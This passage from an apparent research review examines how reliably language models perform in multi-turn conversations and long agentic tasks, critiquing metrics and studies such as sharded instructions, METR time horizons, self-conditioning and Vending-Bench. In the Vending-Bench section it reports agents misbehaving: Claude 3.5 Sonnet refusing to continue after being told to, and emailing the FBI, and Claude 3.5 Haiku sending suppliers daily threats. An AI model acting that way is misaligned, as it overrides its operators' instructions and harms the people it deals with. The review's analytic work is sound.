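| SHARDED, simulated user at 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

Setting the temperature to zero made the models much steadier when they received one message, but their unreliability in conversation was still about 30, even with the simulated user also at zero. Some variation remains at that setting, as it did for the Princeton agents, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

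The last two rows also suggest that some of the measured unreliability comes from the test. With GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 1, unreliability fell from 49.8 to 38.5 when only the simulated user's temperature changed. Like the customer in τ-bench, the simulated user varies from run to run, and may word the shards differently or reveal them in another order. The size of this effect is uncertain because there are only 40 instructions. One instruction that changes from steady to mixed results moves the average by up to 2.5 points, so the difference amounts to about four or five instructions.

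### Proposed causes

Laban and colleagues found that answering too soon was associated with failure. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored an average of 30.9, while those in which it waited until the last fifth averaged 64.4. A model that answers early has to fill in missing details with assumptions, which later messages may contradict. However, this comparison mixes different instructions, and some of them may be harder and also lead to earlier answers.

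The models also seemed to build on their own wrong answers. Their final answers in SHARDED were 20% to 300% longer than their answers to a single message. Even fully correct programs were 27% longer in SHARDED. In one arithmetic conversation, a small Llama model invented four pastries before the user had described any, kept revising the invented details, and finally gave the calories for only one of the two kinds of pastry in the problem.

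Longer replies were associated with lower scores on five of the six tasks. The team compared conversations about the same instruction, which removes differences in difficulty. The 20% of conversations with the shortest replies averaged 40.7, and the 20% with the longest averaged 35.6. This difference is much smaller than the one for early answers, and it is unclear whether long replies lower scores, since a model may also write more once a conversation has gone wrong.

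Models neglected the middle of the conversation too. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents with each message. By the eighth message, 20% of the citations were to the newest documents and 8% were to those from the second or third message.

The team did not test any of these habits by changing it alone. They are plausible explanations, but the evidence for them is correlational.

### The two measures on pass/fail tasks

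Aptitude and unreliability can show whether a model that gets worse is failing the same instructions every time. Laban and colleagues explain the measures with a model whose average over ten instructions falls from 90% to 60%. If it now passes six instructions on every run and fails the other four on every run, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead passes nine instructions on six or seven runs out of ten each, and fails the tenth on every run, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

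They do not show why results are mixed, and for a pass/fail task they discard nearly all the information about how often the model succeeds. Software usually calculates a percentile by interpolating between neighbouring scores. For one instruction run ten times, that gives the following values.

| Successes in ten runs | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
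| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 20 to 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A model that goes from nine successes to six therefore keeps an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability rises from 10 to 100. These scores would be the same whether the model has become erratic, the conversation has made the task harder, or the simulated user sometimes reveals the shards in an unhelpful order. A fall from ten successes to two also leaves aptitude at 100, although most users would say the model had become much worse at the task.

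This affects four of the six tasks: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools and arithmetic. Captions and summaries receive scores between 0 and 100, so their percentiles can show whether the best runs got worse. The published averages of 16% and 112% combine all six tasks.

Like the Princeton team's outcome consistency, unreliability depends on accuracy. Suppose a model has the same probability of success on every instruction and its runs are independent. With ten runs per instruction and a success rate of 90%, its average unreliability would be about 30. If only the success rate changed, falling to 60%, unreliability would rise to about 96. Aptitude would be almost 100 in both cases.

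The observed figures are lower because real instructions differ in difficulty. GPT-4o-mini averaged 50.4% in SHARDED on the pass/fail tasks. With that success rate on every instruction, its unreliability over 20 runs would have been almost 100, but it was 49.8 in the temperature test. This means it passed nearly every time or failed nearly every time on about half the instructions, so some of the loss in conversation is consistent failure.

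To find out whether conversation itself adds instability, an evaluator would need single-message tasks hard enough to give the same average as SHARDED. If conversations produced more mixed results than single messages at the same average, a lower success rate could not explain the difference. Laban and colleagues did not make this comparison. They found that the weakest models were the most unreliable in FULL, as expected arithmetically when success rates fall from near 100%.

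None of this weakens the comparison between CONCAT and SHARDED, which uses average scores. The models could do the tasks when they received all the information at once, but often failed when the same information came in pieces.

### Misread intentions

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance falls but dispute that conversation is inherently variable. In February 2026, they proposed that models fail because they misread what the user wants. Their argument divides the work into two steps:

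P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation so far, R is the response, and the sum runs over every intention I that the user might have. The first factor describes how well the model carries out a given intention, and the second describes how it infers the intention from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that conversation damages only the second. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model given an incomplete request guesses what an average user would want. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess, and the model treats the next message as agreement.

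This objection is partly about the test, because a person who saw Jay's answer come out as three hours might point out the mistake, whereas the simulated user just adds the next fact. Laban and colleagues believe that real conversations would go worse than their simulations, because real users can leave out information altogether or change the subject. Experiments with real users have not settled the question, though Laban and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which people reproducing a full instruction through a chat left out some details about two thirds of the time.

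To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues added a second language model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the tested model answers. The mediator follows a short set of rules that another model derived from pairs of failed conversations and successful single messages. They used only the four pass/fail tasks, ran each instruction five times, and put the shards in a logical order. Their reliability score is 1 minus the difference between the best and worst run. For pass/fail tasks, its average is the percentage of instructions with the same result on all five runs.

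| Model | Measure | FULL | SHARDED | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Average score | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Same result on all runs | 83.2 | 54.2 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Average score | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Same result on all runs | 90.6 | 46.8 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Average score | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Same result on all runs | 88.7 | 56.2 | 69.9 |

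(The FULL figures for GPT-5.2 are averages of its published task scores. The averages printed in the paper, 92.7 and 85.4, do not match those scores.)

The problem remained in newer models. GPT-5.2 scored lower in SHARDED than the much older GPT-4o-mini. A logical order did not help much, since GPT-4o-mini's score of 53.6 is close to the 50.4 that Laban and colleagues measured.

The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for each model. For GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised the score only to 54.7, and a tool that stores facts from earlier messages raised it to 56.5, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause. But the experiment does not clearly favour misread intentions over too much reliance on earlier answers as the explanation. The mediator had to collect details only from the user and ignore the model's replies, so the rewritten request both clarified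 what the user wanted and removed the earlier wrong answers.

The mediator's success also counts against part of the theory. Liu and colleagues argue that a larger model cannot solve the problem because the user has left out necessary information. Some information is missing early in a SHARDED conversation, but the user has supplied all of it by the end. The mediator worked from the same conversation, with the help of general rules about rewriting, so a sufficiently good model might learn to do the same without a mediator.

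Liu and colleagues take the joint rise in average score and reliability as evidence that ambiguity caused the instability. On pass/fail tasks, however, reliability tends to rise with the average score once a model succeeds more than half the time. If GPT-5.2 had the same chance of success on every instruction, raising its average from 48.5% to 72.6% would raise the share of instructions with five identical results from 6% to 20%. That 14-point gain is not far from the 17 points that Liu and colleagues measured. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that has to guess what the user means may guess differently on each run.

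### Conversations with a document search

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval. Handa and Azad repeated the three conditions in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026), testing ten language models with seven retrieval methods and without retrieval. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations, using 750 questions that require several facts. One question asks when a Real Housewives series began, and identifies the series by its setting, the largest city in the state where the radio station WEKL transmits. In the conversation, Llama-3.3-70B first gave the date of the New York series, then corrected itself once it learned about the radio station.

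The F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Handa and Azad ran each question five times per condition and counted the best answer in each conversation. The table shows the average percentiles for retrieval when all the user's messages were used as the search query. The 10th percentiles were calculated from the published aptitude and unreliability.

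| Measure | No retrieval, FULL | No retrieval, SHARDED | Retrieval, FULL | Retrieval, SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aptitude (90th percentile) | 31.7 | 27.7 | 50.4 | 48.5 |
| 10th percentile | 15.2 | 11.4 | 37.0 | 28.8 |
| Unreliability | 16.5 | 16.3 | 13.4 | 19.7 |

Without retrieval, scores in the best and worst runs fell by about the same number of points, so aptitude fell and unreliability stayed level. With retrieval, aptitude fell only slightly and unreliability rose by 47%. The version without retrieval is closer to the original experiment but did not reproduce its rise in unreliability, which is evidence against a general rule that conversation makes models erratic.

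Scores in the worst runs (the 10th percentile) fell by similar proportions, 25% without retrieval and 22% with it. The best runs lost 13% without retrieval but only 4% with it, possibly because the system searches again after every message, so some runs find evidence that a single search would have missed. The starting level also matters. Short answers are often entirely right or entirely wrong, so the objection about pass/fail tasks partly applies here. A question can go from steady success to mixed results only if the system used to answer it correctly on every run, and the higher 10th percentile with retrieval suggests that there were more such questions.

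With retrieval, Gemma-4-31B's mean score fell by only 0.7 points, but its unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0, because its best runs improved while its worst runs got worse.

Handa and Azad also checked whether the scoring method caused the loss. They had a language model judge the meaning of the answers from three of the ten models, and the average gap between FULL and SHARDED was 3.8 points, compared with 4.1 under F1. The wording of the answers therefore explains little of the loss.

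Part of the loss came from the search. With BM25, which searches by matching words, scores fell 11.7 points from FULL to CONCAT, even though CONCAT involves no conversation. The rewritten question made a poor search query, so the share of necessary passages found fell from 45.6% to 18.6%. An evaluator who compared only FULL and SHARDED would have wrongly attributed this drop to the conversation. But even among pairs of runs in which both FULL and SHARDED had retrieved every necessary passage, SHARDED scored 11.6 points lower. This gap ranged from 4.0 points for Gemma-4-31B to 19.0 for Qwen3-14B, so models differ greatly in how well they combine evidence that arrives over several messages.

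Restating all the clues in a final message recovered 92% to 123% of the gap between SHARDED and FULL for the three retrieval methods that first pick out names or keywords from the query, so the loss was almost entirely reversible. It recovered only 7% to 39% for the other four, which search with the text more or less as written. For those systems, an evaluator would have to fix the search query before treating the remaining failures as evidence about the language model.

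## Long tasks: accumulated slips or a breakdown

An agent that writes software or runs a business can take hundreds or thousands of steps. If it has a small chance of error at every step, it will fail most long tasks even if its behaviour never changes. Yet when a long run fails, observers often say that the agent lost the thread, which implies a breakdown, in which its behaviour got worse as the run went on.

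### The constant-error baseline

Suppose that a system gets each step right with probability p, that p stays the same throughout the task, and that errors on different steps are independent. If a single error spoils the task, the system completes n steps with probability

P(success) = p^n

and its success rate falls to a given level s after n = ln s / ln p steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Half of all runs fail by step |
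|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,932 |

A steep fall in success on longer tasks is therefore no evidence that behaviour worsens as a task goes on. An evaluator needs to find a departure from the p^n curve, such as lower accuracy on the hundredth step than on an equally hard first step. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will instead do better than p^n.

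In Apple's puzzle tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its runs with eight discs, which take 255 moves, and none with nine discs, which take 511. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce the 18.2% success rate at eight discs and a 3.3% rate at nine. A system with a 3.3% success rate would fail 25 runs in a row about 43% of the time. Two puzzle sizes are too few to show that R1's accuracy was constant, but the baseline could explain its fall to zero without a breakdown.

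The baseline also makes instability hard to distinguish from a capability limit. A system with 99% accuracy per step completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 runs, so it will almost certainly fail a hundred times in a row even though it can do every step. The position of the errors can partly help an evaluator tell the two causes apart. Random slips fall on different steps in each run, while a missing ability tends to stop every run at the same kind of step. The scattered pattern of random slips would fit the finding that error-incoherence rises with length in reasoning models.

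### Failures per minute of human work

METR gives agents software and research tasks, records how long each one takes a human, and fits a curve of success against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes one half. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, interpreted the curve as a constant-error baseline in minutes instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate on a task of t minutes is

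P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

The formula predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

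People departed much further from the formula. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 0.4% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. (Ord's own prediction for twelve hours is 6.25%, because he halves the rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopted a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

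P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the failure rate stays constant during the task (k = 1), falls (k < 1) or rises (k > 1). The fitted values of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Taken literally, this means that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, which is the opposite of what a breakdown would produce.

The fitted curve can't support that conclusion, because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at a constant 1% per minute on half of all tasks and 10% per minute on the other half. It fails 5.5% of one-minute tasks. On 60-minute tasks, nearly all of its successes come from the easier half, so it would lose only about 1% of them if the tasks ran one minute longer. The failure rate per minute seems to drop from 5.5% to about 1%, although it stays constant within every task. Ord had raised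 this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved more generally that the same curve can come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Repeated runs can show whether the failure rate is constant or rises within a task. If it is constant, succeeding twice on a 30-minute task is as hard as succeeding once on a comparable 60-minute task, since both require 60 minutes without a failure. If it rises, the single 60-minute run is harder. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds.

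Zhao applied this to METR's data. For the leading models, the median estimate of 1/k was 0.39 in METR's older data release and 0.52 in the newer one. Two successes on a 30-minute task were therefore about as likely as one success on a 39-minute task in the older release, or a 43-minute task in the newer one. A constant failure rate would imply a 60-minute task. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate. For all five leading models in the older release, the 95% intervals pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The newer release gave less stable results. They pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

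Agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence of a breakdown, because an agent that always solves some tasks and never solves others would also produce it without getting any worse during a run. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs ended unanimously, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Many of those unanimous failures may be capability limits. Difficulty for the agent may also grow faster than the time people need. An experimenter has to observe the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

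### Errors in the model's own history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that they could lengthen without making any step harder. They gave a model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added that number to a running total and reported the new total. Because the plan came from the words and the knowledge from the dictionary, the model only had to carry out the steps.

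The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion on 100 sequences of words, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the sequences. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, about 86% of the sequences would still have been free of errors at that point.

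The team also measured worsening directly by calculating turn accuracy, the share of turns in which the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore did not automatically count against later turns. Turn accuracy fell as the sequences went on, a real departure from the baseline. Broken answer formats explain only part of the errors. They affected around a tenth of the outputs, and more for Qwen3-8B, which sometimes wrote the whole sum instead of just the total.

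The models were almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing something else.

Two explanations remained for the decline. The growing conversation might be harder to process, whatever it contained, or the model's own earlier mistakes might lead it to make more. To separate them, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was the same length in every condition, so only its correctness could explain a difference.

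Both explanations were partly right. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

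Larger models overcame the length effect but not self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy fell when the history contained more errors. Testing them only on correct histories would have missed this problem.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With their thinking mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. It is unclear why, but the models may have ignored the errors rather than detected or corrected them. The team's software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning that the team inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse after a history with errors, so writing out reasoning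 was not enough in itself.

The experiment shows that errors in the history cause later errors, which observing failed runs could not have shown. But an incorrect total also makes the task ambiguous. The model can add the next number to the incorrect total, or recompute the correct total from the full list of words. Some of the lost accuracy may come from conflict between these two answers.

Random word choice explains little of the failure. The team found the same trends at temperature zero. They also tried majority voting, in which a model answers each turn several times and the most common answer counts. If a model were right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, a vote among three answers would raise its accuracy to 99.3%, and half of its runs would fail by turn 96 instead of turn 14. With Gemma3-12B, voting helped only slightly. This suggests that its repeated answers to a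 turn often shared the same mistake, so some of the errors were consistent for a given history.

Removing old turns from the conversation worked better. Accuracy improved as the team let the model see fewer recent turns, though this only works when the latest total contains everything the next step needs. Asking Gemma models to recheck their totals helped at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

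The team also gave models many words in a single turn and searched for the longest list the models could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed with more than six words. The last column of this table gives the accuracy per step that would produce each result if the error rate were constant and errors were independent.

| Reasoning model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
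|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's, but the implied difference in accuracy per step is less than 0.2 percentage points, which a test of single steps would barely detect. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may manage much longer lists.

The frequency of self-conditioning outside this artificial task is harder to estimate. Sinha and colleagues searched published notes on failed agent runs for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run was lost. They judged that this happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a test of simulated household tasks. These estimates depend on the team's reading of the notes, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find another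 approach.

### Shopkeeping runs that never recovered

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of the company Andon Labs had already described such repetition in agents running a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, found suppliers, ordered products by email, stocked the machine and set prices. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. At each step, the agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could store notes. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

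Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once. The last two columns give averages over the runs.

| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day context filled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
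| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than twice the human's result, yet in at least one run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked stock and average sales and found that demand was higher at weekends. In its shortest run, it tried to stock products that had not yet arrived. It then announced that the business had closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as theft, and wrote an email to the FBI. When the test software told it to continue, it replied that the business was dead.

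Many runs went wrong in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they could arrive later. When it tried to stock the machine and failed, it began trying to solve a problem that did not exist. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent looked for someone to resolve the supposed problem, then typed its tool calls as ordinary text and made no valid call for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily threats over products that had in fact arrived.

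The first mistake was therefore a consistent error about delivery times, which a clearer email might have prevented. The later behaviour looks more like a breakdown, since the agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours or checking the inventory again. An agent can also recover, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one run. It declared its business a failure early on, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

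Some of the failures don't fit the test's name for this ability, long-term coherence. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a sale, while the fifth reached a high net worth. The four failed agents got stuck near the start, so the length of the task mainly determined how long they stayed stuck. Part of the spread in results comes from the test itself, because a language model wrote the suppliers' replies and the simulated sales included random noise.

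Backlund and Petersson argue that full context windows do not explain the failures. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. But the correlation rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose mean and worst results are identical, as they would be if it had only one run. Even a high correlation would not prove that full contexts cause failures, because an agent that takes fewer actions per day will reach a later date before either event.

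In the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its context had filled up and stopped growing, so growing context length cannot be the whole cause. GPT-4o mini did better with 10,000 tokens of context than with 30,000, and worse with 60,000. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that removing old turns can help, but it could also be chance, because each setting had five runs and results differed widely between runs.

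All of these models are now obsolete, so the results are not a reliable description of current agents. Andon Labs has also replaced the original test with Vending-Bench 2. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents that run several vending sites, describes Vending-Bench 2 as extending the test to a simulated year and its Arena version as a competition between agents with one machine each.

### Wavering within a single chain of reasoning

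Vending-Bench shows a breakdown through an agent's actions. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for an earlier sign, in the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token while it works on one problem. Their signal at step t is

I = D + H

where D measures how much the probabilities have changed since the previous token, and H is their entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The highest value of I in a run is its instability strength. The signal needs only one run, whereas semantic entropy compares several.

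They first tested the signal on 300 grade-school arithmetic problems, using two models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Its AUROC for identifying wrong answers was between 0.66 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Across all the tests on arithmetic and on questions that require several facts, some with models of up to 8 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. This is better than chance, but wavering still occurs in many correct runs and is absent from many wrong ones.

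The researchers call an episode of instability corrective if the model then settles down and answers correctly, and destructive if the instability continues and the answer is wrong. As a rough indicator of which type an episode was, they used the position of the peak within the run. They tested this on 100 new runs of the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. The last two columns are calculated from their percentages.

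| Position of the peak | Runs | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 46% | 26 | 31 |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% | 10 | 19 |
| Second half | 14 | 14% | 2 | 12 |

Runs with late peaks were less accurate than runs with early ones. This held even when the researchers considered only peaks within a fixed early part of each run, which suggests that having less time to recover from a late disturbance doesn't fully explain the difference. The position of the peak is still a poor guide to whether an individual answer is wrong, because half of the 62 wrong answers came from runs with an early peak, which the researchers associate with recovery. The late group also contains only 14 runs, so two or three different outcomes would change its accuracy considerably.

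The signal may also measure uncertainty more than sudden changes of direction. When the researchers used only D on the Llama model, AUROC fell to about 0.52, which is close to chance. With natural logarithms, D can't exceed 0.69, while the entropy of the 50 tokens they recorded can reach 3.9.

Some of the wrong answers may instead have come from a cap on output length. In the main experiments, the models could write at most 128 tokens, and the scorer took the last number in the output as the answer, so a model that was cut off before it finished could be marked wrong. The Llama model got only 9% to 12% of the problems right in those experiments, compared with 38% in the 100 new runs. Harder problems could make a model more uncertain and also require longer solutions, so more of its answers would be cut short. The signal still had some predictive value when the researchers used only the first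 50 tokens, with an AUROC of 0.61 for Qwen and 0.67 for Llama.

On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, higher instability was associated with right answers rather than wrong ones. The models got very few of these questions right, and most of their errors came from runs with low instability. Chen, Cheng and colleagues call such errors stable but wrong, and suggest that they often reflect missing knowledge or a misleading shortcut. An evaluator who treated stable reasoning as a sign of a correct answer would accept most of the models' wrong answers.

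## Bias and variance in the errors of reasoning models

A model can be consistently wrong on some questions and erratic on others, so an evaluator may want to know how much of its total error comes from each. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, using reasoning models from around the summer of 2025. They found that erratic errors made up a larger share of the total when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They therefore predicted that the failures of advanced AI systems will resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The finding about length is sound as a correlation, but the prediction drew heavy criticism, and the researchers have since softened some of their claims.

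### Splitting the error

Statisticians split the error of a prediction into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is how far single predictions stray from their average. In the classical version, a statistician retrains a model many times and compares the copies. Hägele and colleagues instead took one trained model and ran it repeatedly on the same question. Only the random draws changed between runs and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. They then calculated

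error-incoherence = (variance, summed over all questions) / (error, summed over all questions)

The result is the share of the model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model makes the same error on every run, and it approaches 1 when nearly all of the error comes from variance. Unlike within-question variance alone, this share can rise while bias and variance both fall.

For multiple-choice questions, their main version uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p:

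D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Let f be the probabilities that the model gives to the options on one run, and c the right option. The error of the run is −log f(c), which is zero if the model puts all its probability on c and grows without limit as f(c) approaches zero. To find the average prediction f̄, the evaluator averages the logarithm of each option's probability over the runs, turns the results back into probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Then

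average of −log f(c) = −log f̄(c) + average of D(f̄‖f)

The first term on the right takes the place of bias² and the second is the variance.

The Brier version is easier to work by hand, because it just adds up squared differences. Suppose a question has four options, A is right, and the model answers with a single letter. A right run is then (1, 0, 0, 0), the same as the answer key, and has an error of 0. A run that chooses B is (0, 1, 0, 0) and has an error of 1² + 1², or 2. If the model chooses A on 60% of runs and B on the other 40%, its average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), and

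bias² = (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32

variance = 0.6 × (0.4² + 0.4²) + 0.4 × (0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.48

The total is 0.80, which matches 40% of runs having an error of 2. Error-incoherence is 0.48/0.80, or 0.60. The table adds three other cases.

| Behaviour on the question | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, all errors on one option | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
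| Right 60% of the time, errors spread evenly | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

For single-letter answers, error-incoherence is the probability that repeating a randomly chosen failed run gives the right answer, plus half the probability that it gives a different wrong answer. In the second row, that is 0.60 plus half of 0.27. A developer deciding whether to retry failed runs would find this useful.

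When a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same option, the ratio equals the accuracy. If the model improves from 60% to 90% accuracy on that question, its ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and it looks more incoherent, although it has only become right more often. Even when the errors are spread across several options, the ratio for a four-option question with accuracy a lies between a and (1 + 2a)/3, which at 90% accuracy is between 0.90 and 0.93. The ratio for a single question therefore adds little information beyond the accuracy.

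Error-incoherence is more informative over a set of questions. The two imaginary models both scored 60%, but model A's error-incoherence is 0 if its wrong answers never vary, while model B's is between 0.60 and 0.73.

The guesser in the last row of the table looks half incoherent even though it knows nothing, so a high value does not prove that an ability broke down. A value of 0 does not prove a capability limit either, because consistent errors can have other causes. The calculation also assumes that the answer key is right.

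The two versions also give very different levels. An option with a probability of zero would make the Kullback-Leibler error infinite, so Hägele and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to every probability. A wrong single-letter answer then has an error of about 27.6. With that rule, both models in the first two rows would score above 0.999, and the uniform guesser would score 0.93. In the main results, the commercial models stated a probability for each option, which reduces the effect unless they gave the right option zero. Hägele and colleagues report the same trends with both versions, so the trends are more trustworthy than the levels.

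### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The commercial models were Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The open ones were Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, run in thinking mode. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

| Test | Task | How the 30 runs differed | What the evaluators compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | Ten sets of worked examples, three runs each | Options or stated probabilities |
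| MMLU | Multiple-choice general knowledge, 5,700 questions | Ten sets of worked examples, three runs each | Options |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 repairs to real software | Random draws only | Which unit tests the code passed |
| Model-Written Evals | Questions about, for example, whether the model would resist being shut down | Random draws only | Options, or the text of free answers |

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. On GPQA, every model's error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. The level and the rate of increase were nearly the same for Qwen3 models of all sizes, although the larger ones were more accurate. On SWE-bench, where length was measured by the number of actions, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while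 o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

Both bias and variance were larger on the questions the models reasoned about for longer, but variance grew faster. The ratio's tendency to rise with accuracy cannot explain this, because the models were less accurate on those questions. Nor is it enough that harder questions cause more mistakes. A model that lacks the knowledge for a question could give the same wrong answer 30 times, and bias would then grow faster. One possible reason is that slips accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, as they do under the constant-error baseline, and different slips lead to different answers.

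The evidence from the other two tests should be interpreted more carefully. On SWE-bench, a single unit test that the code passes on a share q of the runs has an error of 1 − q and a variance of q(1 − q), so the ratio of variance to error is again the pass rate. Agents were limited to 250 messages and one hour per task, and if an agent reached either limit, the scorer treated the program as unchanged. If some runs on a task finished a working repair and others reached a limit, the results would therefore vary between runs, although a longer limit might have made them consistent.

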